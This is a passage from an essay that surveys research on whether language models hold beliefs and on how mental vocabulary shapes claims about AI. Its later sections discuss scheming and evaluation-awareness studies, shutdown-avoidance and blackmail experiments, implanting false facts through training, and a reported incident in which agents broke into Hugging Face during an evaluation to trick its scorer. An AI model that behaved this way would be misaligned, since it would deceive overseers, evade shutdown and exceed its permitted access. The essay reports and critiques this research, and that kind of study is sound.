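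Part of this result may have a less interesting explanation. The first prompt asked how likely the event was, without asking for a number, so the reasoning may have ended with a verdict such as "fairly likely". The model would then only have had to convert that verdict into a percentage in its later answers. Deleting such verdicts before asking for the probability would show how much the rest of the text contributes.

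A model's earlier answers can also change its later ones. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its probabilities drift at first. A rational agent's probabilities should not drift on average, because its earlier answers give it no new evidence about the world.

### Confidence that doesn't match the action

The strongest evidence against a single state comes from *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025). They measured how confident seven models were, then put them in situations where that confidence should have made a difference.

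In one experiment, models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus at odds given in the prompt. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. In another, models could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. They searched somewhat more when their confidence was low, but for some models confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In the third, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models had a moderate tendency to keep the answers they were more confident in, and this tendency was no stronger in the two Gemini 2.5 models than in much smaller open models.

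Betting well against a market requires comparing one's own probability with the market's. If the chatbot thinks a delay is 60 per cent likely and the market price implies 80 per cent, the chatbot should bet that the train will be on time. A $100 stake at 20 cents a share buys 500 shares, which each pay $1 with probability 0.4, for an expected profit of $100. The same stake on a delay, at 80 cents a share, has an expected loss of $25, even though the chatbot expects a delay. A model that simply backed the likelier outcome would make the bet with the expected loss, but this would not show that it lacked a belief.

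Pal and colleagues partly ruled this out with a warm-up in which the models bet on a fair coin at the wrong odds. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly. A model could also have revised its estimate by using the market price as evidence. But an estimate that moved part of the way towards the price would still be on the same side of it, so this kind of revision could explain bets of the wrong size more easily than bets in the wrong direction.

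Third, the mismatch might come from the model's preferences. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. A model told to maximise its winnings might instead be avoiding losses.

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations and think both are probably true to some extent. One is that their methods for measuring confidence may miss the state that guides the model's actions, which would fit the methods' differing results. The other is that the model may have no fixed confidence to measure.

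### Numbers that don't fit together

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for information that a model uses but doesn't report. (Wilder is an author of this paper too.) Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease only in the first group. If patients in the first group turn out to be ill more often, the model had information about them that its stated probability left out. In symbols, a complete report requires

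$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{stated probability},\ \text{action}) = P(\text{ill} \mid \text{stated probability})$$

They tested this on four medical tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The equation failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though mostly by small amounts. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama-4 Scout. The models' choices also generally moved in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose. The one clear exception was Llama-4 Scout on the task about children with fever.

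The same models often broke the rules of probability. If the chatbot puts the chance of snow at 30 per cent, and the chance of a delay at 60 per cent with snow and 20 per cent without, it should put the overall chance of a delay at $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2$, or 32 per cent. Yamin and colleagues found large errors on such questions. The models whose actions best matched their stated probabilities weren't reliably better at them. The researchers don't think these errors prove that a model has no beliefs, since an agent can act on a probability that is inconsistent with its others.

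Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked whether chatbots' stated probabilities would allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a chatbot gives "late" a probability of 0.6 and "on time" 0.5, it should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, such errors appeared in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule they tested. Within one conversation, the errors fell to 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for a Gemma 4 model.

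A model that has just given a claim a probability of 0.6 can get 0.4 for its opposite by subtraction, so consistent answers within a conversation are weak evidence that one state lies behind them. Inconsistent answers across conversations are weaker evidence against such a state than they seem, because even a tiny mismatch allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at those odds. Someone who gives a claim 60 per cent on Monday and its opposite 50 per cent on Tuesday has roughly the same opinion on both days.

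### Whether beliefs follow the evidence

A belief should also change by about the right amount when evidence arrives. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some gave nearly the result Bayes' theorem requires, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. Unexpectedly, the rule of thumb often did better on the task.

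For example, suppose the chatbot thinks a delay is 30 per cent likely, and says that operators are three times as likely to announce engineering works before a delay as before an ordinary journey. After such an announcement, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 3 = \frac{9}{7}$$

which is a probability of 56 per cent. If "three times" was a bad estimate, a chatbot that jumps straight to 75 per cent may be closer to the truth. It has then used information that its stated numbers don't contain, much like the models in the medical tasks. The inconsistency is real, but it may lie between the model's explicit estimates and what otherwise guides it.

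Reasoning makes a large difference here. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of imaginary proteins and had models work out from experiments which of eight classes a protein belonged to. Without a reasoning trace, every model they tested strayed far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. The three models that could produce a trace came close to the exact answer in the simpler worlds when they used one. These results are better evidence about calculation than about belief, because the prompt supplied every probability the model needed. Filbry and colleagues also compared each model with its own judgments in a version of twenty questions about animals, and the best reasoning model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

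Changing one belief should not change unrelated ones. *AGM-Bench* tests seven models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models readily accepted new information but also gave up claims that the new information didn't affect. After several revisions, they kept information that had been withdrawn. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better at single revisions but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

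### How far the results conflict

The studies differ in their models, in their tasks and in what they count as failure.

| Study | Strongest models | What counts against a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | An action that doesn't suit the measured confidence |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | An action that reveals information the stated probability omits |
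| Filbry and colleagues, on separate conversations | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B | Probabilities that break the rules of probability |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Answers that one number can't predict |

The age and size of the models probably explain part of the disagreement. Pal and colleagues tested nothing newer than Gemini 2.5, and three of their seven models were small or medium-sized open ones. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models were also much less coherent than their best. But ability can't explain all of the disagreement, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models of its time and was sometimes less consistent than small models.

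The two papers' standards differ even more. Smolin and Wilder estimate separately how each prompt relates to the hidden number, so in their main analysis a model that always demands too much before it bets still counts as coherent. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the best possible one. Smolin and Wilder's prompts all ask the model to reason before it answers, while one of Pal and colleagues' measures of confidence uses a one-letter reply.

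These differences can explain why a model passes one test and does poorly on another, but not why GPT-4o so often bet on the wrong side. If newer models still do this in the Metaculus task, the success on kidney disease and Werewolf will seem to depend on the decisions being simple and clearly stated. If they don't, the earlier result applies mostly to models that people no longer use.

### Searching for truth in the activations

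Unlike these tests, some research looks inside the model, mostly for a state that separates what the model treats as true from what it treats as false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for true and false sentences. On sentences about a new topic, it was right 71 to 83 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model. Like any probe, the classifier may have picked up something the model never uses. Yamin and colleagues add that the true/false labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to read the results as the model's own beliefs.

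Collin Burns and colleagues had avoided labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and looked for a probe whose readings $p^+$ and $p^-$ made this quantity small:

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two readings don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes it for giving both of them 0.5. Readings of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while two readings of 0.5 give 0.25. The method's answers were slightly more accurate than the models' own, and it still worked when the prompt led the model to write wrong answers.

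Levinstein and Herrmann criticised both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). The trained classifiers had the familiar trouble with negation. The method without labels can fail because many properties besides truth, such as being widely believed, satisfy its two conditions. Researchers at Google DeepMind soon demonstrated this by adding the opinion of an invented character called Alice to the text. The method could then find Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

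Evidence from 2025 is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that in more capable models, probes trained on simple statements also work on negated and combined statements and on questions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that the separation between true and false statements collapses as typos and rewording make sentences less like the model's training text. Probes seem to have improved most on the logical changes that made earlier ones fail, but they can still fail on changes that wouldn't trouble a human reader.

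### Facts implanted by training

On easy questions, the truth and a model's belief normally coincide, so a researcher can separate them by giving the model a false belief. If training has made the model believe that the last train leaves at nine when it really leaves at eleven, a probe for belief should classify "nine" as true.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) used this approach to compare methods of implanting facts. It tested whether a model used the new fact in distant inferences, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally like the things it already knew. Instructions in the prompt and direct edits to the weights did poorly. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome had similar trouble. Training on many artificial documents that took the fact for granted often succeeded on all three tests, but it was less reliable when the fact contradicted basic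 knowledge about the world. Models often abandoned such facts under questioning, and probes could tell them apart from genuine knowledge.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary facts, treating a model's belief as structured if the model also gets related facts right. A chatbot that says the last train leaves at nine, but advises a user who will reach the station at ten to take that train, has learned little more than a sentence about the timetable.

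Successfully implanting a fact is better evidence for a belief than a probe alone, because the same training changes both the internal state and a wide range of answers. But the state might still represent what people generally say rather than what the model takes to be true, because the artificial documents also present the fact as common knowledge. Training a model on documents that attribute a false claim to most people, along with clear evidence against it, would help to separate these possibilities.

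### What the results allow each side to say

An interpretationist can say that the strongest models in these studies have beliefs about patients, players and experiments, because one number predicts their answers to questions they haven't yet been asked. The claim is less well supported for weaker models and for tasks like betting against a market. It also depends on whether the belief is attributed to a model or to one instance of it. Much of what an instance believes may come from the text it has written, so an observer should read that text to predict its next answer.

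Smolin and Wilder describe the state a representationalist would look for. If a direction in the activations matched the hidden number for each case, researchers could push the activations along it and check whether all 16 answers shifted together. The work on implanted facts comes closest to this test so far, though it concerns settled facts and not degrees of confidence.

Someone who thinks a chatbot's mental states belong to a character can treat this number as the character's degree of belief. Running the 16 prompts with several personas would show whether the number changes with the character.

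Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Someone who follows Shanahan might say that a belief about a patient requires the ability to go and examine her, and that agreement among answers doesn't provide this ability. But the sceptic can no longer say that the strongest models' answers to different questions are unrelated. She needs another name for what the answers have in common, and to predict whether the model will recommend a test, she will have to use that name much as other people use "belief".

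## What the vocabulary does to users and researchers

If a programmer names a procedure in a travel chatbot CONSIDER, a colleague who reads the code will probably assume that it compares options, even if it only prints "Let me consider both options". The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such names in 1976. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post, quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. Until he proves otherwise, this researcher is assuming that the program understands when he ought to show it, and he may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and then try to convince someone that G0034 carries out part of understanding.

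Even an accurate name can mislead. If CONSIDER did compare fares, the colleague might still assume that it took luggage into account, as a person would. Finding out what a mental word leads people to expect therefore requires evidence about readers, whether or not the word is justified.

Programmers don't write a language model's internal parts by hand, so researchers now give such names mostly to things they find or measure in models. Hwang and colleagues' labels "rethink" and "recall", for example, suggest mental acts but depend only on where a "wait" comes in the trace. The same blog post quotes Philip Agre, who wrote in 1997 that AI researchers aim in practice to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary". Agre thought their vague use of mental words made methods seem more widely applicable than they were and made alternatives harder to imagine, though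 he didn't accuse them of deliberate deception. In *Warren Sack responds in turn*, Sack recalls that he and Agre each got past a problem in AI partly by no longer describing machinery in terms of intentions, plans and goals. Two careers are limited evidence, but they show that researchers can stop describing machinery this way.

### Talking apes and scheming models

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) apply a similar criticism to research on "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals people don't want it to have. They all work at the UK AI Security Institute, so they take the risk seriously. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

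A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new name for the swan, though she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. In his most famous "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

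A verb can also credit a model with something a person did. According to a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not browse. They accept that the comparison with apes is imperfect in one respect, because models' abilities are growing fast. Their examples come from models released up to early 2025, and a word that the evidence did not support for those models may fit a later one.

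*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* is the best example Summerfield and colleagues give. Its researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each one came from an evaluation. The models answered correctly more often than chance, and the paper calls this ability "evaluation awareness". Summerfield and colleagues object that the models were judging transcripts, not their own situation. An image classifier can separate indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

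In plainer words, models can often distinguish transcripts of tests from other transcripts. This wording states what the researchers measured and makes it easier to see what they would still have to find out, but it omits the reason for the experiment. If a model recognised tests and behaved well only in them, the tests would not show how it behaves elsewhere.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
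|---|---|
| The model can tell test transcripts from others | Correct answers about other conversations |
| The model registers that its own conversation is a test | An answer about the current conversation, or an internal state, that changes with signs of a test |
| The model behaves differently because it registers this | A change in behaviour when only those signs change |

The comparison with the classifier is slightly unfair, because a photograph rarely shows the room the computer is in, whereas a model's own conversation is the same kind of text as the transcripts it sorted. The second claim in the table therefore requires a smaller inference for the model than for the classifier. Summerfield and colleagues also say that the paper confuses classification with "first-person subjective experience". Requiring subjective experience sets the standard too high, because a model could behave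 differently in tests, with all the risk that involves, without experiencing anything.

In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems and also to shut itself down. If it sometimes carries on, they may write that it tries to avoid being shut down. To test whether such alarming wording is justified, Summerfield and colleagues propose giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers just as often, "wavers between contradictory instructions" describes both results, and the stronger wording is unjustified. The stronger wording gains some support if the model disobeys the shutdown instruction much more often than it wavers over desserts.

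### In defence of the words

Smith and colleagues share many of these doubts about particular experiments but defend the vocabulary. They give the example of a programmer who says Gemini is confused because it "thinks" he is using virtualenv, when his project uses poetry (both tools manage Python software). Putting it this way helps him see what to add to the prompt. Similarly, someone who says a model believes it is in a test predicts that its behaviour will change if the signs of a test are removed. The paper on transcripts doesn't establish that the model has this belief, but using the word "believes" makes clear what to test next.

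Another defence is that missing a scheming model could be catastrophic, so researchers should count even weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the importance of a claim should not affect how likely anyone thinks it is. The two positions can be reconciled. Suppose missing a scheming model would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. By the threshold rule $1/(r+1)$ used in the experiments on belief, precautions are worthwhile once the probability of scheming exceeds 5 per cent. A researcher who puts the probability at 6 per cent can recommend precautions but can't truthfully write "the model is scheming".

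One of the main papers on scheming is titled *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, and readers have only the papers to tell them what researchers mean. Some researchers would say they never meant that current models scheme, only that later ones might, and that may be what they think.

### How common the wording is

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured human-like wording in research abstracts. Their method hides a phrase such as "the model" in a sentence and uses RoBERTa, an older language model that fills gaps in text, to compute how well different pronouns would fit:

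$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

If the probabilities were 0.3 for "he", 0.2 for "she" and 0.25 for "it", the ratio would be 2 and the score positive. Ibrahim and Cheng count an abstract as human-like if at least one sentence scores above zero. In 158,847 computer science abstracts, the human-like share rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among those about language models, it rose from just over 40 to 48 per cent. In a separate collection of computational linguistics papers, it rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022.

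Usage can hardly have tripled between 2022 and January 2023, so the jump from 11 to 34 per cent must come mostly from differences between the two collections. The trends within each collection are more informative, but they may partly reflect changes in how many sentences about models abstracts contain. If each such sentence has an 8 per cent chance of a positive score, an abstract with four of them has a 28 per cent chance of counting as human-like, and one with six has a 39 per cent chance. A positive score also shows only that a sentence resembles sentences about people, and it may do so without ascribing a belief or intention to anything.

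Ibrahim and Cheng focus more on the assumptions behind the words, and identify five. Researchers assume that human-like methods are best for training models, that a safe model must reason about human values, and that tests designed for people suit models. They also assume that behaviour which looks human should be judged in human terms, such as "sycophantic", and that using a model should resemble talking to a person. Ibrahim and Cheng describe alternatives to each assumption. For example, a model can carry its activations forward from step to step instead of writing its reasoning in English, and developers could treat safety as an engineering problem of keeping outputs within set limits.

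Some of these connections are convincing. Someone who calls a model sycophantic may try to fix it with a prompt about standing up for itself, when the cause is which answers training rewarded. Others are weak. Ibrahim and Cheng treat splitting text into parts of words as human-like, but people wouldn't naturally split "strawberry" the way a tokenizer does. The counts also can't show that words led to assumptions, since researchers may have kept written reasoning simply because it improved answers. Ibrahim and Cheng don't want researchers to stop comparing models to humans, and they credit the comparison with helping to produce step-by-step prompting and instruction tuning. Kambhampati and colleagues take a stricter position and want researchers to stop calling traces "thinking".

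### What users make of the words

People have attributed understanding to chatbots since ELIZA in the 1960s, a tendency called the ELIZA effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that grammar contributes to it. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, and a reader may infer that it means something by what it says. The review acknowledges that such verbs may only strengthen an impression that has other causes. To test whether the verbs help create the impression, researchers have to change only the wording.

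In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) surveyed 954 people about fictitious AI systems, using human-like wording for some participants and plain wording for others. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like terms. Trust seemed to depend more on the kind of product combined with the kind of human-like wording. Emily Bender, one of the best-known critics of such wording, was a co-author, so a bias against finding harm is unlikely to explain the result. But the participants only read about the systems, and someone who has talked to a chatbot for a month may react differently.

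In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues had 2,165 people in the United States use a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system" and replied either in text alone or in text with a voice. The voice made people see the chatbot as more human-like and rate its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings and lowered risk ratings, but only in one of the contexts the researchers tested.

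A human-like phrase can also make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The gap between the two kinds of phrase could be due to chance, so this doesn't prove that "I" made the difference. Still, a rule against "I" would have removed the most helpful wording in the experiment.

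These three experiments give little evidence that mental words reliably increase trust. What a sentence expresses, such as doubt, may matter more than whether it sounds human. None of the experiments compared the "thinking" label that many chatbot users see every day above a reasoning trace with a neutral label such as "working".

### What plain words leave out

If a travel chatbot says that the 9.15 is running when it has been cancelled, a reporter can write that it "displayed false information". The phrase is accurate, but it fits a chatbot with an old timetable, one that has learned to reassure everybody, and one that is trying to keep the user from booking with a competitor. Each needs a different remedy. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Summerfield and colleagues add that a deceiver must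 privately keep an accurate picture of the facts. Both definitions require something like belief.

The word "deception" is too broad. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. "The model deceived its users" could mean any of these kinds of deception, and many readers will assume it means the third.

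Mental words are easier to do without for some problems than for others. Smith and colleagues say that developers can measure flattery by its effects and reduce it through further training, without settling what the model intends. They also mention purely behavioural tests, such as varying how obvious it is that a conversation is an evaluation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Such a test may be all that researchers need to study evaluation awareness, but it won't identify a model that hides its aims equally well whether or not the evaluation is obvious.

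### "Motivated by"

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The report covers OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. It says the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* calls this the "reconstructed motive". Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that agents worked "to trick the scorer".

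Describing the agents as "motivated by" something implies a prediction that a list of their commands would not. If the motive was to understand the scorer, agents that already had its code would have had much less reason to break in, while agents that had only the answers might still have done so. "Seemed" and "mainly" show that the motive is inferred. The inference is only as reliable as the records behind it, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

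In another line, quoted in a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, one agent "decided not to participate". The agent's own text appears next to it and describes another agent's actions as malicious, so readers can see the evidence for "decided". They could replace the word with "wrote that this was malicious and took no part", which leaves open whether the judgment led to the refusal. The blackmail experiments are a reason to leave that open, because removing a model's stated motive hardly changed what it did. One person in the discussion went much further than the report, calling such agents "virtuous" and asking people to honour and remember them. A single refusal doesn't establish a virtue, but the word "decided" makes it seem natural to ask about the agent's character.

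Quotation marks can warn readers not to take a mental word literally, but writers can soon drop them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises a separate METR proposal that companies should find out what "motives" drive misbehaviour, then repeats the word without quotation marks in the second half of the same sentence.

### Rules for writers

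The Associated Press, whose style guide many newsrooms follow, told journalists in 2023 to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems, and not to use "he" or "she" for them. The rule suits news reports, because most readers can't check the evidence behind a word like "wanted". But it is hard to say which words attribute human characteristics. "Recommended" would probably be allowed, although Bender and Inie's stricter standard might exclude it. The rule also offers no replacement for "deceived" when the evidence for deception is good.

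Researchers could use neutral terms instead, as McDermott advised. This works well as an exercise. A researcher who has written "the model is aware of being evaluated" can replace "aware of being evaluated" with a meaningless label such as G0034 and see which of her conclusions still follow from the data. In a published paper, though, readers would not know why G0034 mattered. Technical terms also don't stay neutral. Newcomers can take "attention", for example, to mean that the model notices things.

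A third rule allows a mental word if the writer gives the evidence with it. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such terms can be part of a reasonable description, but ask for caution where experiments haven't established what the term implies. For the travel chatbot, a researcher might write that it "considered the coach fare: when we raised the fare in its reasoning trace, it switched to the train in 16 of 20 runs". Readers then know that "considered" applies to the fare but not necessarily to luggage. But people who write headlines or cite the work later tend to keep the word and drop the evidence, so a title should use the plainer verb, here "recommended".

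Chatbots can't follow the third rule by themselves, because their accounts of their own processing are unreliable. A developer could replace "Let me consider both options" with a list, produced by the surrounding software, of what the chatbot looked up. The list might show that it looked up two fares and two journey times but nothing about luggage.
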